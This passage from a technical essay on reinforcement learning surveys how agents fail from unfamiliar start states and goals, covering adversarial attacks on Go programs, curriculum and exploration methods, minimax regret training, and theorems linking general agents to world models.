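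If X-VLA succeeds from 89.7% of the changed poses in LIBERO-Plus, at least that share must be solvable, so unsolvable poses can't explain π0's 6% success rate. It is less clear that the Atari test's starts are all solvable. They come from a professional's games, but some may fall just before the professional lost a life.

### Rare positions in Go

The tests so far all average over start states that experimenters picked without trying to make the agent fail. A guarantee for every start state must also cover the states an opponent would pick, and in the board game Go, agents can do much worse from those.

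KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary steers the game towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a closed ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger in time and loses the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo's search made 10 million visits to possible future positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. Unlike the peculiar postures in the relay tests, which differed from agent to agent, this weakness is common to programs that different groups trained separately.

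We can think of a position with such a ring as a start state from which KataGo has to play on. If such rings decided one in 100,000 ordinary games and KataGo lost all of those, its average win rate would be only 0.001 percentage points lower. But an opponent who knows about the weakness can produce a ring in game after game.

Nor is this a case of hopeless starts. The games begin from an empty board, and KataGo gets into trouble through its own moves.

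More planning doesn't solve the problem either, even though the known rules of Go give KataGo a perfect simulator. A full game is much too long for sparse sampling, so KataGo's search relies on a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. When the network evaluates ring-shaped groups incorrectly, the search spends most of its time on the wrong moves.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on games that featured the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then systematically tested three kinds of repair:

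- training on positions that people had constructed by hand to contain the weakness
- repeated rounds in which a new adversary learns to beat the program and the program then learns to beat that adversary
- replacing the program's neural network with one of a different design.

Some of the repaired programs withstood the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the repaired program itself. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variants of the ring. The programs had learned to handle particular ring positions without learning to defend rings in general. Tseng and colleagues regard Go as one of the easier settings for this kind of robustness, because the programs are extremely strong on average and have always trained against an opponent that tries to beat them.

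## Training on more and harder start states

Agents often fail from unfamiliar start states because they have trained too little from them, so the obvious remedy is to change the training start distribution μ. The designer has to decide which start states to add and, if the agent can't do equally well from all of them, which failures matter most.

### Growing outward from the goal

When the only reward comes at the goal, episodes that start far away teach the agent nothing at first. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start training next to the goal and gradually move the starts further away. They assume that the simulator can place the agent in any state, that the designer can supply one state in which the task is complete, and that random actions can eventually lead from that state to every relevant start state and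 back. The method works as follows:

1. Begin with the goal state as the only entry on a list of starts.
2. From states on the list, take 50 random actions at a time until there are 10,000 new states, and pick 200 of them at random.
3. Add 100 useful starts from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget them.
4. Train the policy from these 300 states for a few updates.
5. Keep the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 2.

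The filter in step 5 selects starts where the outcome still depends on what the agent does. With a success rate of p, the variance of the outcome is p(1−p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds.

Random actions also ensure that the new starts are physically possible, whereas adding noise directly to a robot arm's joint angles could put its hand inside a table.

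Florensa and colleagues tested the reverse curriculum on two mazes and two tasks for a simulated arm with seven joints. One arm task was to slide a ring down a peg, and the other was to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees, push it forward and turn it back. When training episodes started from positions drawn uniformly from all the test positions, the robot succeeded in about 10% of ring episodes and 2% of key episodes. The ring was already on the peg in about 14% of the ring test positions, so the robot had learned little more than the last part of that task. With the reverse curriculum, it succeeded from a wide range of distant positions.

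Uniform starts worked well in the corridor of 21 cells, where the agent could learn each cell's move separately. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so what it learns in one state can change its moves in others. In one of the mazes, the few early successes sometimes all came from one side of the goal, and the network then learned to move in the direction that worked from that side, wherever it was.

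Florensa and colleagues also tried the method without the filter. It still beat uniform starts but learned more slowly than with the filter. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task, because moving straight towards the goal is often wrong.

The method expands equally in all directions, which is wasteful if the relevant starts all lie in one distant region. It also depends on actions being reversible. If the goal state is a broken glass, random actions from it will never produce a start state in which the glass is about to fall off the table. The robot was stationary in every start state, so the results don't show whether the method would help a walker that has to start in mid-stride.

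### Restarting from the agent's own past

Walking robots have no single goal state from which to expand the set of start states, but states reached by other agents can serve as starts. Lan and colleagues first trained SAC agents partly from states that other SAC agents had reached. On Humanoid, using starts from one other agent raised the failure rate in relay evaluation from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's posture. Using starts from four agents lowered the rate to 24.0%, and using starts from eight lowered it to 11.4%. Adding more agents did not lower it further. Training 16 extra agents first also requires 17 times as much training.

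Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), their method that needs less compute, uses the agent's own earlier states. An agent's movement changes as it trains, so its past runs contain postures that it no longer adopts. STA stores a state if the agent collected a high reward over the next 50 steps, which suggests that the state was controllable. Some training episodes begin as usual. For the others, STA draws five stored states and starts from the one with the lowest value estimate, since SAC's estimates tend to be lower in states from which the agent fails. These extra episodes can be short because most failures come soon after the start.

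The failure rates in relay evaluation were as follows.

| Robot and source of the start states | Ordinary SAC | Starts from 16 other agents | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC agents | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Humanoid, PPO agents | 48.8% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Humanoid, PPO agents trained on disturbed observations | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
| Walker2d, SAC agents | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper, SAC agents | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

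STA used the same three million training steps as ordinary SAC, and its return from the usual start states was at least as high. Much of the improvement came from how it chose stored states. On Humanoid with SAC strangers, picking a stored state at random gave a failure rate of 19.7%, picking the lower-valued of two gave 8.5%, and picking the lowest of five gave 5.8%. On Hopper, where SAC's value estimates barely distinguish failures from successes, choosing low-valued states helped less, and starts from other agents worked better.

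STA agents still run in one particular posture, but they have learned to return to it from others. A failure rate of 25.2% is also far from a guarantee for every controllable state. The stored states all come from the agent's own history, so STA can't prepare the agent for states unlike any it has passed through.

### Exploring more within the training levels

When the start state includes the level, more practice can add start states only from the training levels. Weltevrede and colleagues tested how much this helps in their four-rooms environment. They trained DQN agents from 40 start states and varied how long the agents kept taking random actions, from the first 50,000 steps to the full 500,000. They tested the agents on two sets of 40 new start states. The reachable set kept each training layout and goal but moved and turned the agent. The unreachable set also used a doorway arrangement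 that had not occurred in training.

The benefit of exploration on the reachable set follows from its definition. Every state the agent can encounter in these tests is one it could have visited in training, so a policy that is optimal from all reachable states is also optimal in the tests. Across the experiment's 100 training runs, agents that explored for longer acted optimally in a larger share of the reachable states and did better on the reachable set, although their performance from the training starts was almost the same. Longer exploration also improved results on the unreachable set, which this argument does not cover.

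The benefit faded once exploration stopped. DQN learns from a store of past experience. As training continued, a growing share of that store came from the agent's usual routes, and test performance began to decline. When Weltevrede and colleagues instead sampled evenly from all the state-action pairs in the store, test performance kept improving.

They also froze the early layers of the trained networks and retrained the rest only on data from the best routes. The networks regained their earlier test performance, and those that had explored more again did better. This suggests that exploration had improved the features that the early layers extract from the image, which the network can also use in a new layout.

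### Why practice on reachable states can help on unreachable ones

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different starting arm and background colour. An agent that follows only the best routes always moves down on one colour, left on another, and so on. It can therefore solve all four levels by looking only at the colour, but this rule fails on a new colour.

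The agent can also move between the ends of the arms. If it practises from all four arms on each background, every colour occurs with every correct move, so the colour no longer predicts the correct move and the agent has to use its position. Practising on reachable states thus removes a misleading pattern, and the rule the agent learns also works in unreachable states. This is similar to data augmentation in image recognition, where a program trains on altered copies of each picture so that it learns to ignore irrelevant details.

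The Explore-Go method produces such practice automatically. At the beginning of each training episode, a separate exploration policy acts for a random number of steps, ignoring the reward. The main agent then starts from the state where that policy stopped and learns only from what happens afterwards. In the cross-shaped grid, ordinary PPO solved the training levels but did not reliably solve levels with new colours. PPO with Explore-Go did significantly better on those new levels.

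With 200 training levels, Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 of the 16 Procgen games, possibly helped in three and possibly hurt in two. In the three games where it seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the player hardly moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy reached few interesting states in the other games. The exploration steps also count towards the total number of steps, so the main agent had less data to learn from.

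In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, a later version of the work, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) identify another way extra practice can do harm. DQN estimates the value of an action from the reward it brings and the estimated value of the next state. During exploration, the agent often reaches a state and takes an action its policy would not have chosen. It never sees what the policy's action would have led to, so it has to guess that action's value. When the guess is wrong, the network may fit it by learning new misleading patterns, for example that a certain colour is bad at a certain position.

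Explore-Go reduces this problem because the main agent continues from each explored state with its own policy and observes the results. In four-rooms, with 200 training levels and 200 unreachable test levels, Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with a method that explores throughout training. That method tried a larger share of state-action combinations, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse in new layouts. Explore-Go also improved results in a first-person labyrinth where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Most of these tasks involve reaching a particular state. The experiments also don't fully separate the effects of accurate values and wider practice.

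Practicing from more states in the training levels is unlikely to help when a new level depends on something that never varies in those levels. The robot zookeeper could explore every corner of its training zoos and still misread a new hand-drawn map. The extra practice also doesn't help if the misleading pattern holds in every state the agent can reach. If every training maze had its exit on the right, practicing from more positions in those mazes would not teach the agent to look left.

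### Averaging copies of a trained policy

Diverse states can also be useful after training. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues distill a finished policy by training several new networks to imitate it on states from the training levels. They then average the networks' outputs. This approach requires far less interaction with the environment than training several agents from scratch.

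Their theory covers levels that differ by a symmetry. In their example, a robot arm has to reach a goal, and its shoulder sits somewhere on a circle around that goal. The training levels place the shoulder at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the test levels place it at any angle. The correct joint movements are the same in each case, so the policy needs to ignore the rotation. The following quantity measures how well the training rotations cover all the possible ones:

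κ = max over all rotations g of [ min over training rotations b of ‖g − b‖ ].

The distance ‖g − b‖ between two rotations of the plane that differ by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2). With four evenly spaced training positions, every test position is within 45 degrees of the nearest one, so κ is 2 sin(22.5°), or about 0.77. With eight positions, κ falls to about 0.39. When the input is rotated, the output of an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks changes by at most κ·C, where C depends on the input but not on the rotation. More varied training states lower this bound by reducing κ, and a larger ensemble comes closer to the infinite one.

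To convert differences in actions into a loss of return, Weltevrede and colleagues use an existing bound that is proportional to

1 / ( (1−γ)(1 − γL(1+K)) ),

multiplied by the average distance between the new policy's actions and the best ones, over the states that the best policy visits. L measures how strongly a change in the state or action affects the next state, and K measures how strongly a change in the state affects the action. The bound applies only if γL(1+K) is below 1. With γ = 0.99, this means that a small difference between two states may grow by no more than about 1% per step. A robot that is about to lose its balance violates this condition, so the bound doesn't cover the walkers that failed most often in relay evaluation.

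The experiments go beyond these assumptions. Weltevrede and colleagues report that an ensemble distilled on varied states can do significantly better in new levels than the agent it imitates, and that the same approach helps policies learned from recorded behaviour.

### Rewarding a variety of successful runs

Reinforcement learning usually rewards each run separately, so a policy can settle on one way to succeed and lose the others. A changed start state may block the one it kept. In *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) instead score several runs from the same state together. They multiply the runs' average return by a measure of how much the runs differ, with both factors between 0 and 1.

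Suppose the score is the success rate multiplied by the share of distinct routes among four runs. If all four succeed by the same route, the score is 1 · 0.25 = 0.25. If three succeed and all four take different routes, the score is 0.75 · 1 = 0.75. Every action in the four runs receives the same credit, so the unsuccessful run also becomes more likely. This keeps alternatives available, but the objective can give a higher score to a policy that succeeds less often.

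Hamid and colleagues' algorithm, polychromic PPO, returns to selected states from earlier runs, generates eight new runs from each, and scores them in sets of four, so it generally needs an environment that can return to earlier states. They started from pretrained policies in two families of grid worlds and a set of tasks that test algorithmic creativity. They report higher success rates than standard methods and better performance when they substantially changed the start state.

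### Which failures count most

When the policy is too limited, some of the state is hidden or training ends too early, better performance from some start states can mean worse performance from others. The designer then needs a rule for comparing policies that do well from different start states.

Suppose there are three start states, A, B and C, and two candidate policies.

| Start state | Probability | Best possible return | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
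|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average return is 0.8 · 1.0 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.81 for policy 1 and 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.69 for policy 2, so policy 1 ranks higher under this criterion. Minimising the average gap gives the same ranking, because the best possible returns don't depend on the policy. Policy 1 nearly always fails from B, but B is too rare a start state for this to outweigh policy 1's advantage from A.

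The two policies have the same worst-case return, because both earn zero from start state C. No policy can earn more from C, so training to improve the worst case would be wasted effort.

A compromise is to average over the worst fraction of start states, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Its verdict depends on the fraction:

- For the worst 10%, only C counts, and both policies score zero.
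- For the worst 20%, B and C count equally. Policy 1 averages 0.05 and policy 2 averages 0.25, so policy 2 is better.
- For the worst 40%, half of the weight falls on A, and both policies average 0.525.
- For larger fractions, policy 1 is better, as it is for the average over all starts.

Choosing the fraction therefore requires a rough idea of how many start states are hopeless. If they make up 10% of ρ, a criterion based on the worst 10% is useless.

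Worst-case regret avoids this. Regret is another name for the gap, and worst-case regret is the largest gap across the states. Policy 1 has gaps of 0, 0.5 and 0, so its worst-case regret is 0.5. Policy 2 has gaps of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so its worst-case regret is 0.2, and it is the better policy by this measure. State C does not affect the comparison because both policies have a gap of zero there. A minimax regret policy makes the largest gap as small as possible, and so gives the strongest every-state guarantee that the available policies allow.

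Choosing policy 2 for this guarantee lowers the average return by 0.12, and policy 2 would still be the choice if B came up once in a million episodes. Regret also depends on the scale of rewards in each level. If one game awards thousands of points and another awards one, the first will dominate the search for the largest gap unless the designer rescales the scores.

### When minimax regret ensures success

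Dennis and colleagues show that a minimax regret policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, provided three conditions hold. First, every outcome is either a success or a failure. Second, rewards vary among successes, and among failures, by less than the gap between the lowest reward for a success and the highest reward for a failure. Third, some single policy succeeds in every level where any policy can.

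This reliable policy's regret is at most the spread of the rewards for success in solvable levels, and at most the spread of the rewards for failure in unsolvable ones. Both spreads are smaller than the margin, so its regret is always below the margin. A policy that fails in even one solvable level has a regret of at least the margin there, so it can't minimise the largest regret.

Without the condition on rewards, minimax regret can select a policy that fails in a solvable level over one that succeeds in every level. Suppose failure earns 0, slow success earns 0.2 and quick success earns 1. A policy that succeeds everywhere but slowly has a regret of 0.8 in a level where quick success is possible. Another policy succeeds quickly in that level but fails in a hard level, where the best possible return is 0.2. Its largest regret is only 0.2, so minimax regret selects it.

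Discounting can cause the same problem. If an immediate success earns 1 and γ is 0.99, a success after 69 steps earns slightly less than 0.5. The spread among successes is then larger than the margin, so the guarantee no longer applies. A long maze may therefore need a reward that depends less on speed.

### How PAIRED searches for difficult levels

To train for minimax regret, the designer has to find the start states where the agent's regret is large. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, uses three programs. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. The antagonist is a second agent, and the adversary designs the levels. In a maze task, each round works as follows:

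1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update their policies to increase this number, and the protagonist updates its policy to reduce it.

Both agents earn zero reward in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gains nothing from proposing one. If quicker solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist learns, the adversary has to propose harder mazes.

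In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its policy alone. If the adversary and the antagonist also can't do better by changing their policies together, the protagonist is guaranteed to have a minimax regret policy. This follows from the minimax theorem, because the two can be treated as one player who wins exactly what the protagonist loses. Without this coordination, the equilibrium ensures only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which may be a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

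The result also holds for methods that don't use two agents. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that if any agent and level designer reach an equilibrium of this game and the rewards satisfy the conditions above, the agent can solve all solvable levels.

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on hand-designed mazes not used in training, giving each of five trained agents ten attempts. They compared it with training on random levels and with training against an adversary that minimises the agent's return.

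| Training levels | Success in Labyrinth | Success in Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary that minimises return | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

Random obstacles rarely form long corridors, so agents trained on them had little practice following them. A separate experiment with the Hopper robot used an adversary that minimised return and could push as hard as the robot. This adversary made the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward stayed at zero, whereas PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable. But PAIRED's agents still failed most attempts at the two hardest mazes, although both were solvable, so training had not reached the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

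### Replaying levels with high estimated regret

Prioritised level replay uses a simpler search. It generates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, keeps the levels with the highest estimates and returns to them more often. It needs no adversary or second agent, but it has to estimate regret from the agent's own runs. According to *TRACED* (2025), a version called PLR⊥ tested two ways of doing this.

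Positive value loss averages how much better than expected the runs turn out, counting shortfalls as zero. The idea is that an agent that keeps doing better than it predicted still has something to learn. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's current value estimate from the highest return it has achieved in the level so far, which stands in for the best possible return.

Both estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a maze is solvable, but the agent has never solved it and expects to fail. Its best return and its value estimate are both zero, so the estimated regret is zero, while the true regret is 1. The maze gets the same estimate as one with a walled-off goal, so the search does not select it, even though the agent needs to train on levels like it.

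Chance can cause the opposite error. In a level where a coin toss decides whether the return is 1 or 0, the agent cannot improve its result, so its true regret is zero. If the agent correctly expects a return of 0.5, maximum Monte Carlo still estimates its regret as 0.5 after one lucky run. Positive value loss gives about 0.25 if the coin toss comes immediately, because half of the runs beat the expectation by 0.5. The search may then keep returning to a level from which the agent learns nothing. PAIRED has this problem too, because it compares the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average.

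Better estimates are still an active topic. *TRACED* and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* both propose new ways to approximate regret.

### Why training can stall even when regret is known

Even if regret could be calculated exactly, an adversary that seeks the highest regret can keep the agent from practising levels it could learn to solve. Suppose two levels look identical, but the exit is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. The agent has one try and earns 1 for success. Whatever it does, its regret is at least 0.5 in one of the levels, and choosing a door by tossing a coin achieves this minimum. Suppose the same agent also fails in 40% of its attempts at some mazes that it could learn to solve. The doors give a regret of 0.5 and the mazes only 0.4, so the adversary keeps proposing the doors. The agent already has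 a minimax regret policy, so practising the doors cannot lower its maximum regret, and it never gets to practise the mazes.

This is the stalling that Beukman and colleagues describe. It doesn't contradict the success guarantee, which assumes that one policy can succeed in every solvable level. No policy can do so here because the agent can't see which level it is in.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates the two kinds of loss. For any distribution over levels,

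average regret = shortfall from the best single policy for that distribution + irreducible regret.

Irreducible regret is the regret that remains even for the best single policy, because regret compares the agent with policies that already know which level they are in. If the two door levels are equally likely, every policy that picks a door has an average regret of 0.5, all of it irreducible. In the mazes, all of the regret is shortfall. A search for shortfall alone would therefore choose the mazes, but the designer would have to know the best single policy for each distribution to measure shortfall.

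Training may also fail to settle at all, since each player keeps changing the problem that the others have to solve. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) proves convergence for a version in which the level designer chooses probabilities for a set of levels and earns a bonus, weighted by α, for spreading them out. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the method finds a policy at which the slope of the training objective is smaller than ε. The number of updates is at most on the order of

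Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴),

where Δ measures how far the initial policy is from the best one and ℓ measures how sharply the objective can bend. Halving ε can multiply the second term by 16. A smaller α brings the designer closer to choosing only the worst levels, but it also increases the bound.

A small gradient doesn't mean that the largest regret is small. In the long chain of states discussed earlier, the gradient was almost zero even though the policy was far from the best. A policy can therefore satisfy the convergence theorem and still fail from start states where a better policy would succeed.

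## When the goal varies as well as the start state

A household robot may have to fetch a cup in one episode and close a window in the next. It then needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a description of the goal as an input. Each episode begins with a start state and a goal, drawn as a pair. Like the level, the goal stays fixed during the episode, so we can make it part of the start state. As long as the agent sees the goal, a single policy is still best for every pair, and the three guarantees apply to pairs as they did to states.

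But if each goal is to reach one particular state, N states give up to N² pairs of start and goal, so the floor of 100 cells has 10,000. When only the start varied, an average gap of 0.02 allowed failure from two cells. With pairs, it allows failure on 200 of them, enough for the agent to never reach two of the cells from anywhere. The number of goals grows even faster when they have several stages. The same floor has 10 billion goals of the form "visit these five cells in this order".

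### Learning about many goals at once

An agent can't practise all these pairs, so it has to apply what it learns about one goal to others. A universal value function, V(s, g), helps with this. It is a single function, usually a neural network, that estimates the value of state s for goal g.

When moves are deterministic and only reaching the goal earns a reward, a state d steps from the goal has a best value of γ^d, as in the earlier navigation example. A perfect universal value function therefore contains the distance between every two states. Distances can be chained. If the hall is 4 steps from the kitchen and the garage is 6 steps from the hall, the garage is at most 10 steps from the kitchen, so

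V⋆(kitchen, garage) ≥ V⋆(kitchen, hall) · V⋆(hall, garage).

With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.656 · 0.531, or 0.349. An agent that has mastered both halves of the journey therefore has enough information for the whole, even if it never trained on that pair of start and goal. But a network can fit the values of both halves perfectly and still give the wrong value for the whole, because ordinary training doesn't force its estimates to obey the inequality. The designer has to build the inequality in or have the agent plan through intermediate states.

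Varying the goal also makes failed runs useful. If the agent aimed for the garage and ended up in the garden, the run still shows how to reach the garden. Relabelling replaces the original goal in the stored run with one the agent reached, and recalculates the rewards. In the corridor of 20 steps, random moves almost never reach the end, but one attempt in eight reaches cell 3. By training on relabelled runs, the agent learns to reach cell 3 reliably, which makes cell 6 a realistic goal, and so on. Practice spreads outward from the start states, whereas in Florensa and colleagues' reverse curriculum it spreads outward from the goal.

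Relabelling can mislead the agent when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lever opens a vault once in 100 pulls. Only the lucky runs end inside the vault, so every run relabelled with that goal shows the lever working. To correct this, the agent also has to train on goals chosen independently of the run's outcome. Relabelling also adds no practice on goals that the agent never reaches.

### Any reward function as the goal

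Some goals are more complicated than reaching a state. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from recorded moves without rewards and receive a reward function only afterwards. These agents learn to predict how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose a policy makes 7 discounted visits to the kitchen and 3 to the hall. If the reward is 1 for each kitchen visit and 0 for each hall visit, the policy's value is 7. If the reward is 1 for each hall visit and −1 for each kitchen visit, its value is −4. The visit counts don't depend on the rewards, so the agent can calculate the policy's value for any reward function without further training. However, different rewards call for different policies, so the agent needs a separate set of visit estimates for each policy it might adopt.

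A popular method, forward-backward representations, compresses all of this into two networks. One describes the current state, action and task, and the other describes the future state. Multiplying their outputs gives the estimated number of visits to that future state. Zheng and colleagues checked these estimates from the start states of episodes in two tasks for a simulated walker. Many were negative, which is impossible for a number of visits, and others were enormous. The researchers blame networks that are too simple and guesses about actions missing from the recorded data. Their own method, which relies on recorded actions and a different network design, kept most estimates in a plausible range. An agent can therefore accept any goal as input and still have badly wrong values for many goals.

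### A guarantee for every start state and every goal

To meet a guarantee over a wide range of goals, an agent has to know a good deal about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim. It assumes that the environment is finite, with fixed transition probabilities, and communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. There are no rewards or discounting, and the agent either achieves its goal or fails.

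The simplest goals specify a set of states or actions and when the agent must reach it, which can be now, at the next step or eventually. Designers can combine these goals into a sequence and offer several sequences as alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine by completing a series of steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

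Richens and colleagues call an agent optimal if, for every goal and every start state that can occur, no other policy has a higher probability of success. Real agents fall short of this, so the theorem uses a weaker definition. A bounded agent satisfies

P(success) ≥ (1−δ) · (highest probability of success that any policy achieves)

for every goal of depth up to n. Here δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy. In earlier terms, the gap is at most δ times V⋆. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. If the best policy succeeds only 1% of the time, the agent must still manage 0.9%, so hard goals aren't exempt.

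The theorem states that anyone who can observe what a bounded, deterministic agent does for each goal can work out every transition probability p in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For p = 0.5, this gives the following values.

| Failure rate δ | Goals of depth up to 101 | Goals of depth up to 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
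| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.071 |

The last row describes an agent that may be only 1% as successful as the best policy. The bound is too loose to show anything about what this agent knows at a depth of 101, but at 10,001 the probability can be recovered from its behaviour to within about 7 percentage points.

### How either-or goals reveal a probability

The proof is a way of questioning the agent. Suppose a robot can push a swing door that opens with some probability p, and we want to find p by watching the robot. We give it a goal with two alternatives:

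- press the red button first, and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes
- press the green button first, and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes.

After the first move, the robot can't affect the outcome. Whichever button it pressed, it has to return to the door and push it ten times. It can always get back because the environment is communicating. Its choice of button is therefore a bet on how often the door will open. If p is 0.7, the odds are as follows.

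| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

We raise k from 0 to 10 and note where the robot switches from green to red. An optimal robot switches at 7, so we estimate p as 7/10. A robot with δ = 0.2 must also switch at 7, because at every k the worse bet is less than 80% as likely to succeed as the better one. With δ = 0.5 it may switch anywhere from 6 to 8.

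In general, let X be the number of openings in m pushes and k* the value at which the robot switches. Its choices on either side of the switch imply that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that X is t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1+t²), and the same bound holds below the mean. So k* is at most 1/√(1−δ) standard deviations from the mean. The mean is mp and the standard deviation is √(mp(1−p)), so dividing by m gives an error in p of at most √(p(1−p)/(m(1−δ))). Each push uses two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. The button adds one more, so n = 2m + 1, which gives the formula in the theorem.

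This questioning can all be done from one start state. Reaching the goals takes the agent to every part of the environment, so it has to know about places where it never starts. Varied goals are therefore enough for the theorem, and also requiring success from every start state adds nothing to it.

### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if all its goals concern only the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the desired states. A robot that chooses the door more likely to open will choose the front door whether the front and back doors open 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 49%. If all actions in a state have the same effect, a robot that always takes the first one is optimal for every one-step goal, whatever that effect is.

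The either-or goals work because they make the agent compare a probability with a threshold the questioner chooses, not just with the probabilities of other actions.

### What the theorem means for building agents

A designer who wants this guarantee for long goals has to give the agent the information in an accurate model of the environment, or have the agent learn it. An agent can do without accurate transition probabilities when it has a single reward function, but it needs them when it must handle every sufficiently long goal.

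The required goal length depends on the probabilities. With p = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be about 0.005, or five times p. An agent can meet the guarantee at that depth while treating the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with a model. One could recover the probabilities just as well from a huge table that listed the right first move for every either-or goal. A designer can therefore still choose between an explicit model with a planner and a network trained directly to act, but the theorem implies that the network needs no less information about the environment.

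Their experiment also shows how hard the guarantee is to meet. They trained agents on random moves in an environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth and amount of data they tested, each agent completely failed at some goal that another policy could achieve. The worst-case δ was therefore 1, so the theorem gave no guarantee. Even so, the questioning method recovered the transition probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Good average performance was enough for the method to work in practice, at least in this small environment.

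The theorem also requires a communicating environment. An environment with many levels isn't one, because no action leads from one level to another. The theorem can apply within each level, but it doesn't establish what an agent must know to handle a new one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of changes to the environment itself must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues argue that handling such changes takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they may not be enough to determine which of two variables influences the other when both change together.

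### Weaker assumptions and a stronger objection

Some of the theorem's conditions are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin between the red and green buttons wins half the time at every k. This is at least half as good as the best bet, so the robot meets the bound for δ = 1/2 on these goals without knowing anything about the door.

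Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most seven openings in ten pushes" amounts to a long list of alternatives, one for each possible order of openings and failures, whereas he uses goals with only two, such as one opening or three failures in a row. If p is 0.3, one opening has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.343 and four failures 0.240. An optimal robot therefore bets on three failures rather than one opening, but on one opening rather than four failures. From these two choices alone, we can infer that p lies between 0.276 and 0.318. For goals of depth n, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

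The result holds even when the agent can't see the state at all, because the goals still refer to the true states and set no time limit. After its first bet, the agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and it may succeed without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to what it observes need not know the hidden states, and that penalising slow success might make the theorem false. Most practical tasks penalise delay, which limits how far the theorem applies.

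Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that the guarantee itself is unrealistic. They prove that if a deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, its failure rate exceeds any fixed limit once the goals are deep enough. For example, if an agent is 99% as likely as the best policy to complete a sub-goal, and a goal repeats that sub-goal 100 times, the agent is only 0.99^100, or 37%, as likely as the best policy to complete them all.

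They therefore ask for good performance only on goals that test one particular transition. If an agent has a failure rate of δ below 0.5 on suitable goals of this kind, its behaviour reveals that transition's probability with an error of at most

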